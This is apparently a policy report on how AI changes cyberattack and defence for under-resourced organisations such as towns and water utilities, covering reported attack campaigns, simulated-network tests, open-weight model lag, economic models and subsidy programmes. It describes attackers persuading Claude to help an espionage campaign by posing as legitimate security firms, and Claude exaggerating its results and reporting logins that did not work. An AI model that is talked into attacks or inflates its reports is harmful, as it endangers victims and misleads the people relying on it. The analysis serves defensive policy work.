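| Assessing AI that affects people's rights or safety | Binding policy for US federal agencies; a mixture of law and guidance elsewhere | A senior agency official can waive some US requirements |
| Refusal of a security request | Company policy | The developer |
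| Keeping a flaw private for 90 days | Custom, sometimes reinforced by contract | The finder, ideally after talking to the supplier |

Officials are most likely to be too cautious where the law sets conditions instead of a flat ban. A county lawyer who isn't sure whether a log contains personal data may forbid all use of outside models, even though the law wouldn't stop staff from using AI to scan county-owned code that contains no personal data. The lawyer has little reason to take a risk, because people rarely blame an official for an attack that an unused tool might have prevented.

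Nobody appears to have measured how much useful defence is lost this way. US federal agencies would be a good place to start because they publish lists of their AI uses and mark those they consider high-impact. If two agencies classify the same kind of code scanner differently under the same memorandum, at least one is following its own interpretation.

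## What AI can attackers use, and what holds them back?

Attackers avoid most of the delays that hold up a public body, but they have limits too, some of which affect spies more than criminals. A criminal who wants an AI model needs no security authorisation, privacy review or budget vote. People who favour wider access for defenders often conclude that the rules burden only one side. During the June suspension of Fable and Mythos, for example, the R Street Institute argued that attackers could still use open models with competing capabilities while defenders waited.

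### What attackers have done with AI

The best-known case is still the 2025 espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools and persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms.

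Even these attackers had an approval process. People chose the targets and decided when Claude could move from scouting to breaking in, which stolen logins it could use and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human review took two to ten minutes. A defender's closest equivalent is approval to install a patch, which can take months at a water plant. The attackers also had to check Claude's results because it often exaggerated them, reporting logins that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery.

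Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes later attacks, several of them on public bodies. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The team's AI agents searched network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

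Attackers also hit smaller organisations. One French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics, such as parties, think tanks and their software suppliers. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A small firm can therefore lose its data through a supplier even if no one chose to target it.

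These attackers did serious damage without the strongest models. They used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which anyone can buy, and Anthropic found no cyber misuse of Fable or Mythos. Restricting Mythos seems to have kept it from these groups. Most of their methods were familiar, such as stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on unpatched systems.

Anthropic argues that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled people. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't compare the campaigns with similar attacks carried out without AI. It also picked these cases because they were notable, and it can see only what people do with Claude, so its records don't include attackers who run open-weight models on private computers.

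Misuse looks more ordinary in a larger sample. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. People used 69% of the accounts to develop attack tools, mainly malware, and only 6.5% to move through a network after breaking in. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. The rating measures how worrying the misuse looks, not whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

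### What models can do in tests

Anthropic's cases cover only the attackers it caught. Tests on simulated company networks measure more directly what the models can do. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's NCSC reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack, though none finished it. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress. A full attempt cost about £65. The models' activity was noisy and fairly easy to detect.

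That finding was out of date within weeks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 soon did almost as well.

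In July, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test, the models had to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

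However, the testers had switched off the closed models' usual safeguards, so these scores don't show what a criminal with an ordinary account would get. The safeguards on Kimi K3, the open model, didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For that criminal, the gap between the models was probably smaller than the scores suggest, and Kimi K3 may have been more useful on some tasks.

The gap in ability also shrank quickly. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Kimi's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Each of its successful attacks cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Neither model could break into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, which has no deliberately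 planted way in. A week earlier, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models could break in, again with their safeguards off.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (closed) | 2 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | The two strongest closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
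| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| December | Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | 2 of 10 |
| December | Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | Every completed run |

Ten attempts are too few to show a small difference, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead of one success over Mythos 5 could easily be luck. The simulated networks also had no human defenders. On The Last Ones, the model started with access to the network and was not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests are therefore a poor guide to an attack on a bank with overnight security staff, but a better guide to what could happen after someone gets into the network of a town whose only IT officer has gone home.

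### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters because a developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw a model once it has published the weights. To estimate the lag, researchers find an older closed model that scored about the same as a new open-weight one, then count the months between their releases.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute therefore estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

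Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of cyber ability. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5, and UK AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

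The lag is months rather than years in all of these estimates, but its exact length is much less certain because it depends on which test the researchers use and on a handful of leading models. UK AISI considers its results on simulated networks weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

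Open-weight models can be only months behind closed models and still be much less capable, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. Kimi K3 was probably only months behind in July, yet it couldn't gain full control in any of the 41 exploit tests. Martin reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If that is right, attackers could next year get a model able to break into Zero Energy.

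The lag might grow if developers of closed models could stop others from copying them. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), of distilling Claude, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. It is unclear how much this has improved their models' hacking ability.

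R Street's claim about competing open models was premature in June. The best open model then was about as good at hacking as closed models from the previous winter, and no open-weight model is known to have completed The Last Ones by then. The claim is much closer to the truth now. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available in November, so the defenders chosen to use Mythos Preview had about seven months before anyone could download a model of comparable hacking ability.

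### What still limits attackers

An attacker with an open-weight model no longer has to worry about bans and faces few refusals. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Computing costs are a minor obstacle to a single attack. At list prices, a long run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Running the largest open models privately takes expensive hardware, which a state can buy and most criminals would have to rent. Some criminals steal access to AI services instead. The activist in Anthropic's September report used stolen access keys for a month, and a ShinyHunters affiliate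 used a victim's key for about three weeks. The victim paid the bill, and the attacker's activity appeared under the victim's name.

Attackers who depend on commercial models can still lose their accounts. Anthropic took ten days to map the 2025 espionage campaign, banning accounts as it found them. A ban only interrupts someone who can steal another access key, but strict access controls can keep attackers out. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without gaining access to it.

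Attackers still need people, but fewer of them and with less training. In the September cases, humans chose most targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. AI helps lone activists and small gangs most, because intelligence agencies could already hire skilled hackers. The agencies are instead short of analysts who can make use of the stolen material.

Unreliable output usually does less harm to criminals than to defenders. If a model makes up a password, a gang can try the next company, but a town that installs a faulty AI-written patch may lose its payroll system. Spies have more reason than criminals to be careful, because one clumsy attempt can reveal an operation they hoped to hide for months.

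Detection still stops some attacks, but AI is making it less reliable. The Russian group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite it until they no longer did. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can update their products. That is a serious problem for a small organisation that relies on antivirus software to detect known threats. A team that also watches for unusual behaviour, such as an employee's account copying a whole database at night, is more likely to notice an intruder.

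State groups also answer to their governments, which may forbid an attack that could provoke retaliation. Criminal gangs face no close equivalent. Government restraint does little to protect a town, though, because spies can steal its residents' data without provoking a crisis.

Criminals are more likely to be arrested than hackers who work for an intelligence service and stay in their own country. A gang member who lives in or travels to a cooperative country may go to prison, as a French member of ShinyHunters did after an American court sentenced him in January 2024. Suspected affiliates of the group were still active in 2026. One of them carelessly exposed a server's address and several access keys, which could help investigators. Anthropic shared information about these cases with the authorities but mentions no arrests. Cross-border investigations can take years, while one of the suspected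 affiliates' break-ins went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

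## How do unequal defences change the balance between attack and defence?

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws. Researchers describe which side gains more in terms of the offence–defence balance, which is how much each side must spend to prevail. The best-known calculation suggests that defenders eventually gain the advantage if both sides keep investing, but this doesn't help a town or small company that doesn't invest.

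### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a race to find zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system contains N flaws, and that the attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

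A × (N − D) ÷ N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's ten, leaving nine that only the attacker has found. The table shows what happens as the attacker's effort grows. The last column applies the same formula to a defender who doesn't keep up.

| Flaws the attacker finds, out of 100 | Zero-days if the defender finds as many | Zero-days if the defender still finds only 10 |
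|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |

The middle column shows Garfinkel and Dafoe's main result. Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found most of the flaws. They compare this to a border wall. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so a complete wall is much more than twice as effective.

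The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the race, and that each extra hour of searching finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't change the basic pattern. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws, which seems plausible when both sides use similar models, defenders do better, because a flaw that both sides have found is no longer a zero-day.

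Another simplification matters more for small organisations. The model treats everyone who wants a flaw fixed as a single defender, and it counts the flaw as closed once that defender has found it. But a supplier may find and patch a flaw months before a town installs the patch, and the model can't represent such delays because it has only one round.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides some experimental evidence that attackers don't have a built-in advantage. In its contests, AI agents attacked their opponents' systems while keeping their own running. When defenders got credit only for protection that kept services available, the difference between attackers' and defenders' success was not statistically significant. But both sides worked under the same constraints, which isn't true of a water plant with four employees and its attackers.

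### Defenders who don't respond

Murphy and Stone object that this kind of reasoning relies on defenders spending in proportion to the risk. Trailing-edge organisations often don't, because some underestimate the danger and others are too disorganised to act on it. An organisation may also spend less than would be best for everyone because part of the damage falls on other people, such as customers whose card details are stolen. So even if the balance favours defenders in principle, an organisation that stays in the last column of the table isn't protected.

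Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a more hopeful view from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It thinks AI can be a net benefit to security, but that defenders must adopt it at least as quickly as attackers to succeed. Trailing-edge organisations are the least likely to do so.

Until recently, many under-resourced organisations escaped attack despite weak security because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. An attack is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost. The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate this. It assumes that every successful attack earns $50,000, and that an attempt succeeds 1% of the time against an organisation that patches slowly and 0.1% against one that patches quickly.

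| Cost of one attempt | Break-even chance of success | Average profit per attempt on the slow patcher | Average profit per attempt on the fast patcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 4% | −$1,500 | −$1,950 |
| $500 | 1% | $0 | −$450 |
| $100 | 0.2% | $400 | −$50 |
| $40 | 0.08% | $460 | $10 |

When an attempt costs $2,000, neither organisation is worth attacking, and the slow patcher has saved money on security without harm. At $100, only the slow patcher is a profitable target, because better patching is still enough protection. At $40, the fast patcher has to improve its patching again.

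A gain of $50,000 is roughly in line with figures from the yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, a telecoms company. The average ransom payment in 2025 was $139,875 and 69% of victims paid nothing, according to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*. That works out at about $43,000 per victim. Gains vary a lot, though. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks by the security company Sophos, found a median payment of $769,000. State and local governments paid most often, at 72%, which makes a town a more attractive target than you would expect from its budget.

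The low costs in the table are harder to check. In British tests, the computing for a successful simulated attack cost around $40. But attackers still need people to choose victims and collect the money, which limits the number of attacks even when each attempt costs very little.

Cheap attempts also make more organisations worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attackers can afford to fail repeatedly if each failure costs little. They can then target niche and custom-built systems that used to take too much manual work to attack. A county's home-made permit system, for example, may no longer be protected by its obscurity.

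Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken another restraint, the fear of being caught. Investigators often identify attackers by their reused code, working hours and habits, and an AI agent may leave fewer of these clues. Murphy and Stone also doubt that attackers' wish to avoid provoking governments will be enough to restrain them, because restraint gets harder to coordinate as more people are able to attack, and because attackers misjudge the consequences. For example, the group blamed for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said it hadn't meant to cause widespread shortages.

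### The exposure window

The exposure window is the total time a defender takes to put a protection in place minus the time an attacker takes to build a working attack. If the window is zero or negative, the defender was ready in time.

The example below starts on the day a supplier publishes a patch. The attackers take three days to work out what the patch fixed and write an exploit, and they look for targets in the meantime. All the numbers are illustrative.

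| Step | Leading-edge firm | Local government |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the patch | Same day | 5 days |
| Find the affected machines | 1 day | 7 days |
| Test the patch | 2 days | 3 days |
| Get approval for downtime | 1 day | 14 days |
| Install the patch | 2 days | 2 days |
| Steps that run in parallel | Finding, testing and approval | Testing and approval |
| Total delay | 4 days | 28 days |
| Attackers' delay | 3 days | 3 days |
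| **Exposure window** | **1 day** | **25 days** |

The firm has enough staff to do three things at once, so its total delay is two days shorter than the sum of the time each step takes. The local government has one IT officer, who can't test the patch before finding the machines that need it. The manager's approval is the only step that happens while the officer works.

This affects which improvements are worth paying for. An AI tool that cut testing from three days to one would save the local government no time, because the officer would still be waiting for approval. An automatic list of machines that cut the search from seven days to one would shorten the window from 25 days to 19. If the manager approved urgent updates in advance instead, the window would fall to 14 days without any AI.

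Faster attackers make less difference to the local government than to the firm. If attackers needed one day instead of three, the firm's window would grow from one day to three, while the local government's would grow from 25 days to 27. A long window is dangerous only if somebody attacks during it, which is more likely when attempts are cheap.

Defenders may already have less than three days to patch a flaw before attackers can exploit it. In 2025, either Murphy or Stone exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published descriptions and the software's record of code changes. Defenders used to have longer. A working exploit for the flaw behind WannaCry became public about a month after Microsoft's patch, and the attack came a month after that.

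Defenders can't control some of the delay. In 2014 programmers fixed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. Many web servers and browsers got the fix quickly, but owners of industrial controllers and network firewalls had to wait for each manufacturer to add it to its own product, test it and release an update. That took weeks, and if the manufacturer had gone out of business, the update never came. These delays add up because each company has to wait for the one before it. A public body may also spend months buying an AI tool, but it doesn't have to repeat that wait for every patch.

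### A model of unequal access to AI

An organisation's choice of defence also affects other organisations, because attackers may give up if enough potential victims are well protected. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) explored this in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* using an evolutionary game, a model in which players copy others who are doing better. In their game, 100 attackers choose whether to attack, and 100 defenders choose between a strong, expensive AI defence and a weak, cheap one.

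In the main example, the strong defence stops 82% of attacks and costs 0.41 units, while the weak one stops 75% and costs 0.20. The defender's payoff is the benefit of being protected, minus the cost of the defence and the expected loss from attacks that succeed. The paper's settings give these payoffs:

| Defence | Attacker's payoff from attacking | Defender's payoff under attack | Defender's payoff when nobody attacks |
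|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −0.51 | 0.165 | 0.34 |
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.188 | 0.35 |

An attacker who stays away gets nothing, and one who attacks gains only against weak defences. Each defender does slightly better with the weak defence, whatever the attackers do. As defenders copy one another, they drift towards the weak defence, attackers keep attacking, and each defender ends up with a payoff of 0.188. If every defender had chosen the strong defence, the attackers would have stopped and each defender's payoff would have been 0.34.

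Bashir and colleagues then added committed defenders, who always use the strong defence and represent government agencies, security vendors and regulated companies. Other defenders began to copy them, but the strong defence remained expensive and a few committed defenders couldn't keep the population secure. When a subsidy covered the committed defenders' costs, six among the 100 were enough.

The number is so small partly because, under attack, the weak defence is only 0.022 better than the strong one. The model averages the six subsidies over all 100 defenders and adds the result, 0.025, to the payoff that others see from strong defence, which is just enough to make strong defence look better. But a real town would notice that its neighbour got protection for free and that it would have to pay for its own.

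To see whether the result depended on the chosen numbers, Bashir and colleagues ran 10,000 games with random settings.

| Committed defenders | Share using strong defence | Rate of attempted attacks | Rate of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 0.393 | 0.134 |
| 6, without subsidy | 81% | 0.375 | 0.108 |
| 6, with subsidy | Almost 100% | 0.360 | 0.088 |
| All 100 | 100% | 0.362 | 0.091 |

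Subsidising six defenders cut successful attacks by about a third, mostly because more attempts failed and not because attackers gave up. Results varied widely between games. With no intervention, 58% of defenders on average already used the strong defence, so whether defenders drift towards weak defences depends on the settings.

It also depends on a questionable assumption in the main example, that a successful attack costs a weakly defended organisation less than half as much as it costs a strongly defended one. Buying a cheaper product doesn't reduce what a town loses in an attack. If both organisations lost the same amount (0.22), the strong defence would be the better choice under attack, though the weak one would still be slightly better in quiet times.

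The model's case for subsidies is weaker on cost than on security. With ten committed defenders, the subsidy raised defenders' average welfare by 0.041, from 0.274 to 0.315. That gain equals the subsidy's cost per defender, and the model doesn't count the cost to taxpayers.

Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers in their model are all alike and never adapt, and that real subsidies have budgets and rules. These attackers also meet defenders at random, so the model can't show what happens when attackers seek out the weakest organisations. It also has no suppliers whose repairs protect thousands of customers at once.

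### How fixes reach small users

The protection those suppliers provide is the best reason to doubt the pessimistic view. A small firm that uses Windows, an iPhone and a cloud email service gets much of its security from Microsoft, Apple and Google. When they use a frontier model to find and fix flaws, the firm benefits without having access to the model, and it often doesn't have to do anything to get the fixes for cloud services.

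In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tested whether early access to Claude Mythos Preview had this effect on suppliers. The study compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models, in the six months before and after the launch. The Glasswing firms' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or by 36 per firm each month. Disclosures of flaws that could do serious damage rose even more.

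China has its own disclosure rules, and its firms are smaller, so the comparison isn't ideal. When Mosk instead used 26 large firms from outside China, with data up to May, the increase was smaller but still considerable, at about 40%.

The extra discoveries did not slow repairs of the flaws that became public. Suppliers fixed outside researchers' reports at least about as quickly as before, and Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix. Mosk could only measure flaws that somebody had fixed and disclosed, so these results are consistent with the backlog in open-source projects.

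Software from other companies may also have benefited. Independent researchers often earn money by reporting flaws to suppliers. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in code from other suppliers outside China. An earlier trend may explain part of the fall. Still, small suppliers without Mythos may have gained when researchers who could no longer compete with it turned to their code.

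There is little sign so far that publishing more flaws has helped attackers. They had used only 2.4% of the flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026, and 1.4% of those from the other large firms. After the launch, published exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws, which gives attackers ready-made tools, rose by about two-thirds relative to the other large firms, roughly in line with disclosures. The number of exploited flaws did not change noticeably, although the data rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise.

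That result should reassure small organisations less, because Mosk mostly counts attacks within three months of disclosure and has no data on whether customers installed the patches. Attacks on cheap routers and cameras often come later. For the Chinese firms' exploited flaws, many of them in such devices, the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication. A shop that never updates its router could be hacked long after those three months.

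Relying on suppliers also spreads harm. Verizon (2026) reports that breaches involving a third party rose by 60% in a year and now make up 48% of the total.

### Basic controls still matter

Many attacks don't depend on a software flaw. In the Sophos survey, malicious emails and phishing together caused half of the ransomware incidents, and stolen login details caused another 23%. Exploited flaws caused 18%, down 14 percentage points from the year before, so a free Mythos account wouldn't have stopped most of the incidents.

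Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, might have stopped more of these attacks. Sophos also examined 661 cases its staff had handled, and in 59% of them this protection was missing where it was needed. Organisations often had it on cloud accounts but not on remote-access systems or old applications. In the survey, 66% of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted recovered it from backups. In the break-even example, multi-factor login lowers the attacker's chance of success, and good backups lower the expected ransom. Sophos sells security products, and because it surveyed only victims, its figures can't show how many attacks these controls prevented.

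Software flaws play a larger role in Verizon's figures. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that exploited flaws became the most common way into an organisation for the first time, at about 31% of breaches. Verizon looks at all kinds of breaches, while Sophos asks ransomware victims what they think happened, but in both studies most attacks start with something other than an exploited flaw. Patching still deserves attention, because the organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

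### When the average improves but the weakest lose

Software from large suppliers can improve while attacks on small organisations become cheaper. In a group of 100 organisations, for example, 80 might have good defences and 20 weak ones.

| | Yearly chance of a breach, good defences | Yearly chance of a breach, weak defences | Expected breaches | Share suffered by the weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
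| Before AI | 5% | 10% | 6 | 33% |
| After AI | 1% | 20% | 4.8 | 83% |

In this invented case, total breaches fall by a fifth, so the national average would improve. But the risk to weakly defended organisations doubles, and they suffer five-sixths of the breaches. If they include hospitals and water plants, the public could be worse off even with fewer breaches.

Breach data don't yet show either change clearly. Verizon's latest figures cover November 2024 to October 2025, before the first Mythos model, so they can serve only as a baseline for measuring the effects of the 2026 models. Mosk's results cover 2026 and are consistent with an improvement in large suppliers' software, but they count flaws rather than victims.

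Some evidence suggests that small organisations do worse once an attack begins. In the Sophos survey, 34% of victims with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Sophos thinks the smaller organisations are falling further behind. The survey doesn't show that AI caused the gap, and it leaves out organisations with fewer than 100 employees, which include many small towns and utilities.

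Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Small- and Medium-Sized Business Snapshot* (2025) found ransomware in 88% of smaller companies' breaches and 39% of larger companies' breaches. These widely quoted figures measure ransomware's share of breaches, not how often companies are breached. Larger companies may suffer many other kinds of breach, which would lower ransomware's share.

Verizon's 2026 report describes many attacks on small businesses as opportunistic, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* (2026). Attackers chose victims more for their stolen login details (38%) or unpatched devices at the edge of the network (29%) than for their industry or revenue. That fits Murphy and Stone's prediction that being small will offer little protection, but the attacks took place before the strongest models existed. To show that AI is concentrating risk,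 researchers would need to find breach rates rising faster among weakly defended organisations than well-defended ones, and none of these studies measures that.

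## Which remedies have been tried, and have they worked?

Most attempts to help weaker defenders are less than a year old, and for most, the only published information is an announcement or a count of participants. The table groups the main ones by the obstacle they address. Anthropic's cohort for states and the faster FedRAMP route also removed obstacles, but neither provides towns with staff to install patches.

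| Obstacle | Remedy | Size | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | OpenAI's subsidies for defenders | $1 billion | Some usage figures |
| Lack of staff | Center for Internet Security's pilot with OpenAI | Not announced | Apparently none yet |
| Lack of staff | Project Watershed 250 in Texas | 13 companies, six months | Apparently none yet |
| Lack of staff | Water Watch Center | Five monitoring firms | About 100 utilities made contact |
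| Slow repairs | AI Cyber Challenge | Seven finalists | 43 of 63 planted flaws patched; new flaws found later |
| Slow repairs | UPGRADE, for hospitals | More than $40 million | Tools still in development in June |
| Wrong priorities | CISA's patching directive | All federal civilian agencies | Too early to tell |

### Cheaper models

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) offers $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. It gives priority to groups including water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The $1 billion is hard to compare with a government grant because OpenAI doesn't explain how it values access to its own products.

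A week later OpenAI agreed to give American governments at every level 50% off usage and to waive its usual licence fee of $15 per user a month. In the earlier illustration, where scanning and checking cost the same, halving the price of the model would cut the combined bill by a quarter.

After hackers attacked American water systems in the summer, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. It reports that teams reviewed code, wrote patches and confirmed fixes while water service continued, but it doesn't say how many flaws they fixed. OpenAI also held a meeting for utilities that together serve more than half the US population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure only measures attendance. Big-city utilities could account for most of it.

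NATO is one of the largest known users outside the US government. Its Communications and Information Agency has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. At the illustration's average price of $3.36 per million tokens, that would cost about $1 million a month. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO staff also built and ran AI agents in an exercise in November. Token counts measure how much NATO uses the models but not whether its networks are safer, and NATO has specialists that a town lacks.

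Ukraine may become a more useful test. *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian government plans to use OpenAI's tools to automate some security work on critical infrastructure. The $1 billion mentioned in the article matches OpenAI's worldwide commitment, so Ukraine's share is probably much smaller.

### Help for organisations without security staff

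The Center for Internet Security's pilot, announced on 3 September, pairs OpenAI's models with people who can explain the results. State, local and tribal governments and infrastructure operators use the models to find, check and rank flaws, and get training and help with repairs. The center has promised to publish guidance and lessons for other public bodies. The most useful results would be how many flaws participants fixed and how many staff hours this took. If the pilot reports only the number of flaws found, a town won't be able to tell whether the same approach would make its systems safer.

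Project Watershed 250, which began on 31 August, offers Texas water utilities free services from 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, a specialist in industrial systems. The services include AI tools, simulated attacks and help with fixing the problems these reveal, according to CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists all the companies and reports that federal officials may extend the approach to other states.

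Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, but Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* doesn't give the number of participants. The pilot runs until about the end of February 2027. The launch announcements don't identify who will pay for the services after that.

The Water Watch Center grew out of DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts who began by helping six water utilities in four states, according to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's *First water utilities take volunteer cyber help* (2024). The volunteers helped with basic protections, maps of the utilities' networks and plans for responding to attacks.

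In August 2026 the group and the National Rural Water Association opened the center to add paid monitoring. According to Cybersecurity Dive, five security firms install software on the networks of utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. When the software detects a possible attack or a vulnerability, the firm sends the utility an alert and a report. The utility can then fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer.

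By late November, nearly 100 utilities in 26 states had contacted the center, and the first were under round-the-clock monitoring (Industrial Cyber Brief, *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring*, 2026). *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) gives a figure of more than 100, but its headline overstates what happened, because a utility can contact the center without installing the software. Even 100 installations would cover only about 0.2% of the roughly 45,000 small US systems.

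Jake Braun, one of the organisers, said connecting utilities to the monitoring service was one of the most expensive parts. The center has enough money for its current work, but Braun thinks the federal government will eventually have to pay if the service is to reach tens of thousands of utilities. He also described a utility with two employees, one of whom ran the town's Fourth of July parade; better alerts won't help that utility unless somebody has time to act on them.

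### Why use an intermediary?

An intermediary can get access to a model, connect it safely and judge its answers once for many clients. If a specialist spends four hours checking a flaw in a pump controller, every owner of that controller can use the result.

| Intermediary | What it can do with AI | What the client still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Managed security provider | Watch many networks and sort the alerts | Approve changes and act on urgent warnings |
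| Cloud company | Find and fix flaws in a service that all its customers share | Choose safe settings and control who can log in |
| Shared state service | Buy tools and employ specialists for many towns | Join, and give the service access |
| Volunteer team | Explain findings and help with repairs | Keep the protections working after the volunteers leave |

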